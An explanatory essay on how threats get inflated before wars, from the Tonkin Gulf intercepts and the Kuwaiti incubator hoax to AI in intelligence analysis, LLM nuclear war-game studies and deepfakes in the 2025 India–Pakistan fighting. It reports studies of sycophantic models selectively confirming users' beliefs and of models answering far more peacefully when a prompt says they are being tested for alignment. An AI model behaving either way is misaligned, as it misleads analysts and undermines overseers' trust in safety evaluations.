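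For two hours the destroyers fired at targets that appeared on radar and then vanished. The crews thought they had dodged more than two dozen torpedoes, but the sonar operators were hearing the noise of their own ships turning at speed. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, reported that the "entire action leaves many doubts" and suggested a search for wreckage in the morning, but Johnson ordered the strikes without waiting for one.

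Three days after the supposed attack, Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, with only two senators voting against it. According to AP's *US govt skewed intelligence to enter Vietnam War* (2005), the resolution empowered Johnson to take "all necessary steps" in the region and opened the way for committing American forces on a large scale. Officials had already drafted a similar resolution in June, so the incident gave them an opportunity more than a motive. Prados (2004), in *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident, 40 Years Later*, similarly concludes from tapes of Johnson and McNamara that they were ready to escalate even on suspect intelligence.

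### How analysts misread the messages

The warning from Phu Bai was based on part of a message telling North Vietnamese boats to prepare for *hanh quan*. American marines there translated this as "military operations", but it can also mean a long journey. The message mentioned no enemy or target. One of the boats it named had been damaged on 2 August and needed fuel. The navy post in the Philippines realised the message was about refuelling, but gave its translation a lower priority, so it came out two hours after the shooting had stopped.

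NSA staff produced the translation that seemed to confirm the attack by combining two separate messages. In the first, the North Vietnamese said they had shot at two aircraft and "sacrificed two comrades". In the second, they said they had seen aircraft fall into the sea and that an enemy ship might be damaged. The staff also changed "comrades" to "ships", and the result looked like North Vietnam's own report of the battle. Hanyok thinks the first message was about the casualties of 2 August and the second described flares and shells the Americans had fired to light up the sea.

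The timing of the first message should have shown that it could hardly be a report on a finished battle. A North Vietnamese operator had logged it for sending at 22:42, almost an hour before the firing ended, and someone had to write and encrypt it by hand before that. The NSA's translators were unsure what it referred to and decided by what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss".

Johnson had approved the strikes half an hour before this translation came out, so it cannot have prompted his decision, but it probably stopped him from reconsidering. Late that afternoon McNamara and the military chiefs listed five reasons for believing in the attack. Two came from the NSA translation, and two were reports of lights seen from the destroyers. The fifth was the opinion of Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, who was in Hawaii and had seen nothing himself.

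An attack on 4 August should have produced intercepts like those of 2 August, when American listeners heard North Vietnamese commanders tracking the *Maddox*, sending orders and receiving reports. On 4 August they heard no orders to attack, and the last accurate position the North Vietnamese had for the destroyers was hours old. Two days later the North Vietnamese navy sent out a summary of its recent fighting, which described the clashes of 2 and 5 August but mentioned nothing on the 4th.

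The NSA had 59 reports that bore on the supposed attack. Its official chronology, completed in October 1964, used six, all of which suggested hostile intent. Analysts also quoted fragments out of context. One summary included the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy", which sounds like news of a battle, but in the original message headquarters was telling a boat what to do when it met the enemy.

Hanyok calls the first reports mistakes and the later summaries "deliberately skewed". He found no sign that the White House had pressed the analysts for a particular answer, and thinks they believed in the attack and explained away evidence that didn't fit. His colleagues disputed parts of this. Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, accepted in the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) that the case against a second attack was convincing, but set out to refute some of Hanyok's other statements.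 Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). It is therefore much clearer that there was no second attack than why the NSA kept saying there had been one.

The public could not read Hanyok's study until 2005. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, cites a *New York Times* report that senior NSA officials had resisted releasing it because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

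In September 1964 almost the same thing happened again. Two other destroyers fired nearly 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. The military chiefs prepared another air strike, but this time they also ordered a search the next morning. The searchers found no debris or oil, and the strike never took place. Johnson already had the Tonkin Gulf Resolution by then and may have had less reason to act, but the search shows that a useful check in August would have taken little time.

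### The babies in Kuwait, autumn 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. By early September Kuwaiti officials in exile were saying that Iraqi soldiers had stolen hospital incubators and left the premature babies who had been in them to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story at a press conference on 9 October, though he added that he didn't know how many such accounts could be confirmed.

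The next day a 15-year-old girl introduced only as Nayirah spoke to the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, an informal group of members of Congress rather than an official committee. She said that while volunteering at the al-Addan hospital she had seen soldiers take babies from their incubators and leave them "on the cold floor to die". Her written testimony gave the number of babies as 15.

Middle East Watch's *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992) reports that the audience did not know Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, or that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had organised the Kuwaiti side of the hearing. The firm's client, Citizens for a Free Kuwait, got about 95 per cent of its money from the Kuwaiti government. Hill & Knowlton received $5.6 million between August and December 1990 and had 75 people working on the campaign. Sheldon Rampton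 of PR Watch quotes a trade newsletter that says one of them had coached Nayirah.

Other witnesses seemed to confirm the story. On 27 November a man described as a surgeon told the UN Security Council that he had supervised the burial of 120 newborn babies and had himself buried 40 taken from incubators. He was an orthodontist testifying under a different name. Three days later he told Middle East Watch that he had direct knowledge of only 40 burials and that nobody had examined the bodies. By March he said he didn't know where the babies had come from.

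In December Amnesty International reported that 312 babies had died after soldiers removed them from incubators. Its source was a doctor from the Kuwaiti Red Crescent, who later denied giving that figure and said he could vouch for only 72 burials. The number of incubators in Kuwait should have raised doubts about the report. The country had about 200, and at its largest maternity hospital only about a fifth were in use when Iraq invaded. If other hospitals were similar, about 40 babies were in incubators in the whole country.

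Middle East Watch, part of the organisation now called Human Rights Watch, interviewed dozens of health workers at the time who had escaped from Kuwait, and most of those with relevant knowledge denied the story. It said publicly in December and January that it could not confirm the deaths. Some Kuwaiti health workers said that groups linked to their government had told them to keep quiet unless they would support the story.

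Investigators could not check the story properly until after the war, when they could enter Kuwait. In March 1991 Middle East Watch found all of the maternity hospital's incubators still there, including some that staff had hidden. Doctors and nurses at al-Addan said that nothing like what Nayirah described had happened. Cemetery records suggested how the rumour might have started. On 24 August 1990 workers buried 30 infants and fetuses, but 19 of them had died before the invasion and had been kept in morgues. In April Amnesty withdrew its support for the claim.

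Nayirah's identity stayed secret until January 1992, when the journalist John MacArthur revealed it in the *New York Times*. The US embassy in Kuwait still defended the incubator story, citing unnamed witnesses. Middle East Watch replied that nobody had ever named a dead baby or a bereaved parent. Some incubators may have been stolen. Middle East Watch heard of two that went missing, both empty at the time, and The Independent's *Iraq gives back stolen incubators to Kuwait* (1992) suggests there were others. Iraqi forces did kill hundreds of Kuwaitis, and Middle East Watch complained that the invented atrocity drew attention away from the real ones.

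### Whether the story changed the outcome

Television news programmes broadcast parts of the testimony to tens of millions of people, and Bush repeated the allegation at least ten times in the weeks that followed. Seven senators cited it in speeches supporting the use of force. On 12 January 1991 the Senate authorised war by 52 votes to 47. The resolution would have failed if three of its supporters had voted against it.

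So the story could have decided the vote, but nobody has shown that it did. Senators who cited it may already have made up their minds for other reasons, such as Iraq's seizure of Kuwait or the UN's approval of force. The best evidence of changed votes comes from Australia. According to Middle East Watch, several Labor senators there reportedly dropped their opposition to joining the war and gave the incubator story as their reason. They may have given that reason because it was the easiest to defend.

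The story's effect on public opinion is just as uncertain. Almost everyone who followed the news heard it, so there was no comparison group. Americans were also hearing about hostages, oil and real killings in the same months.

### Five checks for an alleged incident

An editor or legislator could have asked the same five questions about both incidents:

- Who saw it, and what is the original record? In 1964 this meant reading the intercepted messages and not just the summaries. In 1990 it meant learning the witness's full name and confirming that she had worked at the hospital.
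- Are the confirmations independent? Two of McNamara's five reasons came from one translation. The doctors who seemed to support Nayirah worked for the Kuwaiti government, and may have been describing some of the same burials.
- What contrary evidence is missing? A real naval attack should have produced radio orders, and dozens of murdered babies should have left grieving parents. It also helps to ask who disagrees and whether anyone has told them to keep quiet.
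- Who gains from the report, and who paid to publicise it? Kuwait's government needed an American army. Johnson was running for re-election against a hawkish opponent and had a war resolution waiting.
- How long was it between the report and the decision, and what could another day have revealed? Johnson approved the strikes less than three hours after the firing stopped. In the case of Kuwait there were three months between the testimony and the Senate vote.

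The evidence for the attack of 2 August 1964 is strong on the first three questions. Listeners had intercepted messages about the preparations, sailors saw the boats in daylight, and there was a bullet hole in the ship. The administration still had a reason to exaggerate, and it did. It said that the North Vietnamese had fired first and left out what the National Security Archive describes as a programme of covert attacks on their coast. A sponsor's interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it does not make the claim false.

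Outsiders can't always get answers. In 1964 the intercepts were secret, and a senator who asked for all of them would probably have been refused. But a senator could still have asked whether the commander at the scene was certain, and how many separate messages supported the conclusion. The Kuwaiti case was easier to check because anyone could have asked who Nayirah was. The caucus's chairmen said they withheld her name to protect her family in Kuwait. That was a reasonable excuse, but they should still have told the public that she had a close connection to the Kuwaiti government.

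### Where AI would enter

The Tonkin case began with an error of analysis, and today AI could be involved in every step of such an error. *Hanh quan* can mean a military operation or a journey, and a model translating it would also have to choose between them. A model summarising several messages could merge two of them and omit their times, and the result would probably read more smoothly than the rambling translation of 1964. AI could also have compared all 59 reports within minutes and shown that a boat supposedly preparing to attack was about to be towed, but only if someone had given it all the reports and asked for evidence against the attack.

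In the Kuwaiti case, a government's paid campaigners publicized an emotional story and concealed who was telling it. AI could make such a campaign cheaper by drafting testimony, inventing more witnesses or producing footage of a ransacked ward. Invented witnesses may be the most dangerous, because they would look like the independent confirmation that careful editors seek. Methods for detecting synthetic video would not have exposed Nayirah, however, because the recording of her testimony was genuine.

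## Checking a threat estimate made with AI

Hanyok traced the Tonkin Gulf error by going back from the summaries to the intercepted messages. Someone who doubts an intelligence estimate made with AI can work backwards in the same way through the steps that produced it. An agency collects images and messages, translates them, flags the ones that look important, summarises those, judges what they mean and briefs decision-makers. American agencies now use AI, or have said they will, at every step. They publish very little about how often these tools go wrong, so much of the concern is based on how the tools work rather than on documented failures.

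### Collection and translation

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, runs an AI system called Maven that finds objects in them. Maven had 20,000 active users by May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page on NGA's website, says Maven helps analysts examine more images and locate more objects (GEOINT means geospatial intelligence).

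Checking more sites can create a false alarm on its own. Suppose that last year analysts checked 200 sites in a rival country and found missile launchers at 10 of them. This year software checks 2,000 sites and finds launchers at 60. An official could truthfully announce that the number of known launcher sites has risen sixfold, but the share of sites with launchers has fallen from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, and the rival may not have built anything. Someone can catch the mistake by asking how many sites the agency searched each time, or by running the new software on last year's images. Wider coverage can also reduce alarm, because it includes quiet bases that a small team would not have had time to check.

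The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the CIA tested some 300 AI projects in a year, in areas including language translation. If a translation model uses the more warlike meaning of a phrase like *hanh quan*, a reader of the fluent English version won't know that the phrase had other possible meanings. To check the translation, an analyst can take the original words to a linguist or to a second model that has no access to the first translation. The analyst can also ask for every reasonable meaning of the phrase and what each would imply.

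AI could help most here by translating every message an agency collects. An agency that translates only the alarming ones can't tell how often the same phrases appear in an ordinary week. With the full set, analysts may find, for example, that a navy mentions "final preparations" whenever it refuels.

### What a flag is worth

Nobody can read everything an agency collects, so software increasingly picks what people look at. NGA describes Maven as directing analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" almost as it happens. Defense One reported that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI would flag trends for CIA analysts to review. Abnormal activity is often harmless, and even a very accurate system will raise mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare.

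Imagine a system that catches 95 per cent of real attack preparations and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless cases. One case in 1,000 is real. Out of 100,000 cases, it would produce these results:

| | Real preparations | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

A flag is right 95 times out of 1,094, or about 9 per cent of the time. A minister who hears that "the system catches 95 per cent of attack preparations, and it has flagged this base" will probably think an attack is almost certain. That estimate is about ten times too high, even though both parts of the statement are true.

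The flag raises the estimated chance of a real attack from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent, which is a good reason to send another satellite over the base but not to bomb it.

Making the system more sensitive would hardly help. If it caught all 100 real cases, a flag would still be right only 9 per cent of the time. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make a flag right about 49 per cent of the time. Flags are also right more often when real preparations are more common. Late in a crisis, when perhaps one case in 100 is real, the original system's flags would be right about 49 per cent of the time. Nobody knows in advance how common real preparations are, so an analyst should repeat the calculation with several plausible rates.

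If a second system with the same accuracy also flags the base, the figure could rise to about 90 per cent, but only if the two systems' errors are independent. Two systems trained on the same pictures will probably misidentify the same snow-covered lorries as launchers.

All of this depends on measuring the false-alarm rate, which requires recording the outcome of every flag, including the unremarkable ones. As a start, the NGA has created formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card" that describes a model's purpose and test results, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The agency had accredited two models when its director described the scheme in 2025. But a model that scores well on stored images may still fail in a war, when the other side is trying to hide or disguise its forces.

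### Three reports, or one report three times

Analysts must then combine their findings, and AI already writes some of the resulting reports, including the CIA report that Ellis disclosed. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported in June 2025 that the NGA was circulating AI-generated intelligence so routinely that it had designed a standard disclosure for it.

The easiest way for a summary to inflate a threat is to count one source several times. Suppose the odds that a neighbour is preparing to attack are 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5 per cent. A report then arrives that is five times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't, so the analyst multiplies the odds by five. With three such reports, the odds become 1 × 5 × 5 × 5 to 20, or 125 to 20, a probability of about 86 per cent.

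That multiplication works only if the reports are independent. If all three repeat one defector's story, the analyst has one piece of evidence, and the odds are 5 to 20, a probability of 20 per cent. If two of the three share a source, the probability is about 56 per cent. A government might reasonably mobilise at 86 per cent and keep watching at 20, so wrongly treating the reports as independent could change its decision even if nobody lied.

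A language model could easily mistake several documents that repeat one source for independent sources. If it reads a defector's interview, an allied agency's report that draws on the interview and a newspaper story based on a leak of the report, it may write that "multiple sources indicate" an attack. The summary then goes into a database, where another model can find it and treat it as a fourth source. To catch the error, an analyst has to trace each document to its origin and count the origins.

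AI could do much of that tracing. It can compare thousands of reports for shared wording, dates and mistakes. Two reports that misspell a village's name in the same way, for example, probably have a common source. But AI can't trace every report, because agencies often hide their sources, even from their allies.

### Drafting the judgment

Ellis said that the CIA's AI tools would "help draft key judgments", the conclusions at the top of an estimate, which may be the only part busy readers read. The tools would also check drafts against the agency's analytic standards, which could catch a missing dissent or an unexplained jump in confidence.

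Sycophancy is probably the main danger at this stage. Research reviewed in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) found that highly sycophantic systems reinforced people's misconceptions in problem-solving tasks and made them rely more on wrong advice, often without them noticing.

A sycophantic model can mislead without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that a person who reasons perfectly but sees only examples chosen to fit their current belief will grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. The paper adapts a classic puzzle in which a player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must work out the rule. Suppose the player guesses "even numbers" and the real rule is "any rising numbers". A helper who offers 8, 10, 12 as another example is telling the truth but makes the player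 surer of the wrong rule. An example such as 3, 5, 9 would have revealed the mistake.

An analyst who asks a model for signs that a neighbour is mobilising may end up in the player's position. The model could return ten accurate reports of troop movements and leave out that the same units move every September. If a colleague asked for signs of a routine exercise and got an equally convincing answer, that would reveal the problem. AI makes this second question quick and easy to ask. Anyone reviewing an AI-assisted estimate should therefore ask to see the prompts as well as the answers.

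How much sycophancy affects real threat estimates is unknown. A threat estimate is a conclusion drawn from data, and *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) points out that earlier studies had shown models changing their stated opinions to suit users but had not tested whether their conclusions from data change too. Most of this research also concerns students and general users rather than intelligence analysts.

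### Automation bias and its opposite

A flawed draft does less harm if its readers are sceptical. People may accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is good (algorithm aversion). Recent experiments with military personnel suggest that automation bias is weaker than many critics feared.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds per image to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some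 university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those shares include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which the paper treats as algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret because it appears, from the number of trials, to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

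The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible as long as the claims about testing are true. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, cautioned in an interview with Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

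In an experiment closer to a real decision, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

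Readers of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, raised two good objections. First, people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. Second, an explanation that lists the system's inputs cannot show which inputs the system left out.

Other research also suggests that people don't trust AI blindly. Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre put people through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and concluded that users may sometimes ignore an AI tool's data completely. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on its precision, human control and international oversight. But the survey measured the officers' attitudes, which are weaker evidence than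 their behaviour would be.

People can also overestimate a threat by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

These experiments probably understate the risk of drafting an estimate with AI. The cadets had to give their own answer before they received any advice, while an analyst who starts from an AI draft may never form an independent view. An agency could have analysts write down their own judgment first, as the cadets did. People may also become less cautious the longer they use a system. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind with a system whose accuracy is constantly high than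 with one whose accuracy varies.

A military's rules can also create the problem. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people to target in Gaza, sometimes approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of hasty approvals were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, better training for operators would not have changed much.

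### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes a dispute over the cause. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

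American forces were using the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

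These statements could all be true. An old record could have listed the building as a military site, the software could have passed the record along as its makers intended, and a person could have approved the strike. Militaries made this kind of mistake long before AI. The United States blamed outdated maps for its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

AI may have reduced the time available for noticing the mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although officers had presumably examined many of them before the war. Shereshevsky worries about the number of targets even if every suggestion is correct. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but don't require them, and armies have often held back simply because they could find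 only so many. A system that suggests 50 lawful targets a day removes that limit.

To establish what part AI played at Minab, investigators would need to know the date of the last image of the building, who gave the warnings and what the software displayed to the person who approved the strike. Amodei's point about human decisions doesn't settle the question, because automation bias is a mistake humans make when deciding. The same software could have helped prevent the deaths by comparing each target record with the newest images and withholding any record that no longer matched.

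At Minab, somebody overstated the danger of a single building. An estimate of a whole country's intentions could go wrong in much the same way if a model keeps using a five-year-old assessment because nobody has replaced it. Readers should ask for the date of the evidence as well as the date of the report.

### The briefing

An estimate may be shortened to a page by the time it reaches a president or minister, and caveats are the easiest thing to cut. Removing one word turns "possibly preparing to attack" into "preparing to attack". Comparing the briefing with the full estimate would expose the change, as it eventually did for Iraq. A language model can make that comparison in seconds and mark every sentence in the briefing that is worded more confidently than the estimate.

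Senior readers can at least see from the NGA's label that a machine produced the work. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* quotes the director's description of "machine-generated GEOINT" that "has not been touched by human hands". Those words don't show how often such products are wrong. The label may also be lost when a staff officer copies the finding onto a slide.

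### Language models in simulated crises

A leader could also ask a language model what to do about a threat. Several researchers have tested how models answer, and news reports often present the results as evidence that AI is warlike. A model can recommend force without overstating the threat, because a recommendation depends on more than a factual estimate, such as how likely an attack is this month. It also depends on the leader's goals, the likely losses in a war and how much risk is acceptable. A model could correctly put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent and still recommend a strike, or wrongly put it at 60 per cent and recommend talks.

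Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne counted how often each model crossed certain thresholds:

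| Share of the model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Threats were therefore nearly universal, and use was common but less so. The figures for use may include some threats, because they seem to count every move at or above a certain rung of the escalation ladder, and a threat of strategic strikes ranks higher than the use of a tactical weapon. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more violent one.

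King's College London's own summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), blurs the distinction between nuclear signalling and nuclear use. It gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, then quotes Payne giving the same figure for games with tactical nuclear use. Both figures could be correct, since a game counts as nuclear use even if only one side uses nuclear weapons, but an editor who confused them would report a nuclear threat as a nuclear strike.

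Payne's games also come closer to testing threat estimates, because the models had to forecast their opponent's next move. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on an escalation ladder that goes up to 1,000, Claude was almost exactly right, and Gemini overestimated it by 55. Yet GPT-5.2 turned very aggressive in games with a deadline, and Claude also climbed high on the ladder. In these games, at least, overestimating the opponent's aggression does not explain most of the escalation.

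The rules of the games explain some of the escalation. Every game produced a winner, and some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not come again. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not account for the whole difference. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions. That is worrying, but all the players were models, so the games don't show how often people would have conceded under the same rules.

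Simpler tests make it easier to see what drives a model's answers. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 640 short scenarios, 100 times each, and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing it was to order a military intervention. The average was about 35. High public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. The drawbacks of intervening had much less effect, and civilian deaths had the least. Other models' averages ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

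In one scenario, which resembles Iraq in 2003, the prompt includes a warning from intelligence services about a possible weapons programme, but no evidence the model could use to check it. The test therefore can't show whether models exaggerate threats. It does suggest that a model could worsen the effect of an inflated threat, because if a government has already frightened the public into supporting a war, a model that gives heavy weight to public support will be more likely to recommend one.

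*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios, swapping the names of the countries involved. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can show that models differ but not which ones are wrong, and developers have since replaced all seven. Any analyst can still use the same method to check an AI-generated estimate by swapping the country names. If the AI treats the same troop movements as an exercise for one country and an invasion for another, the analyst should ask whether the countries' records justify the difference.

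Adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer. In September 2026, Chupilkin asked 20 newer models how willing they were to start a war, again from 0 to 100 (*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*). Half of the prompts began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average score was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it, and all 20 models gave lower scores when it was included. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from about 27 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but when it was added, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12.

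Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive, and few real safety tests would be labeled so bluntly as tests. Still, an agency that buys a model because it gave peaceful answers in a safety test can't assume that it will give the same answers in actual use. Here too, the prompt contained no threat to exaggerate. The stated aim of the war was to force another government to change its policy.

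To test directly for threat inflation, researchers could give models the evidence that analysts had in past crises, some of which ended in an attack, and ask how likely an attack was. They could then compare the answers with what happened and with the analysts' own estimates. They would have to disguise the cases well, since any model trained on histories of the Vietnam War could answer from those histories that there was no second attack in the Tonkin Gulf.

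## What fake war footage has shown and done in recent conflicts

Most of the fake footage from the wars of 2022 to 2026 carries one of four messages: the enemy is about to attack, the enemy has committed an atrocity, our side is winning, or our side should give up. Only the first two inflate a threat directly. Fake victories can make a war look low in losses, which may also help people who want one. Fake calls to surrender usually discourage fighting.

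How people interpret fake war footage depends on who is watching. A fake video of India's navy destroying a Pakistani port may convince Indians that they are winning and Pakistanis that India has just attacked a city.

Fake war footage can be synthetic media, clips from realistic video games, or miscaptioned footage, which is real footage presented as showing a different event, place or time. Any of these can carry any of the four messages, and people often blame AI for fakes made without it.

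In the best-known early deepfake of a war leader, President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers put the video on a Ukrainian television channel's website on 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion. The head looked too big for the body and the voice sounded wrong. Ukraine's government had warned people two weeks earlier to expect such a video, and Zelensky soon posted a real one denying it. Nobody has reported that any soldiers surrendered because of the fake.

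### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it said were nine terrorist sites, an operation it called Sindoor. Pakistan retaliated, and the two nuclear-armed countries stopped fighting on 10 May.

On 8 May a fake video spread on X and WhatsApp in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighter jets. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* reports that the television channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip as official confirmation, and that The Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published articles about the supposed admission. The Times of India later rewrote its article,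 though the web address still contained the original headline. The other three outlets removed their reports.

Checking the video did not require advanced tools. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, noticed that the lips and the words didn't match, searched the web for individual frames and found a press conference from 27 December 2024 with the same journalists sitting in the same order in the same clothes. A detection program then rated the voice as 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated and the pictures as only 3 per cent likely. In Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, reached the same conclusion. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, also identified the clip as a deepfake in *FACT CHECK*, but thought the forger had used that week's news conference.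 The Indian fact-checkers are more convincing on this point because they found the original.

For Indian viewers, at least, the deepfake belongs with the invented victories. The forger had Chaudhry say that "our aim has never been escalation but stability and peace". If anything, Indians who believed the clip would have thought Pakistan weaker and less eager to fight than before. That might have made further strikes look safer, but nobody seems to have tested this.

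### Three monitoring reports

Three organisations collected false posts from the conflict. ISD, a London-based group that studies extremism and disinformation, covered X from 6 to 11 May in *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). It identified false claims from news reports, official statements and corrections written by X users, then looked for the most popular posts that made them. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a Washington think tank, gathered 1,200 posts from several platforms and examined 437 on X for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025). The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani non-profit, recorded about 1,100 posts containing false claims or hate speech, 275 of them on X, for *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues).

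The Digital Rights Foundation got its Indian data from CSOH, so the three samples are not independent. None is random either. CSOH chose its search terms, including "KarachiPort", from fact-checkers' reports, so it was bound to find claims about Karachi's port. None of the three reports gives the share of false posts that used AI, but CSOH found that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides.

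The view counts for individual posts on X at least allow a comparison between techniques:

| Technique | What the post claimed to show | Views | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image | Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins after Indian strikes | 9.6 million | CSOH |
| Miscaptioned | An attack on Karachi port (really a plane crash in Philadelphia) | 2.9 million | ISD |
| Video game | Pakistan's military power, in a montage posted by its government | 2.4 million | ISD |
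| Video game | Pakistani jets shot down over India | 2.2 million | CSOH |
| Deepfake | Chaudhry admitting the loss of two jets | 825,000 | ISD |
| Deepfake | Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | 793,000 | ISD |
| Miscaptioned | Indian strikes on Pakistan (really Gaza) | 727,000 | CSOH |
| Miscaptioned | A newly downed Indian Rafale jet (really a different jet that crashed in 2024) | 611,000 | ISD |

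The most-viewed post was AI-generated, but the two deepfakes each drew fewer views than the video game clips or the plane crash. Almost every item in the table is about winning. The exception is the Trump deepfake, in which he seemed to threaten to destroy Pakistan if it attacked India. It appeared on 1 May, six days before the Indian strikes. Indians could take it as a promise of support and Pakistanis as a threat, so it is the only item in the table that might have made an attack seem closer.

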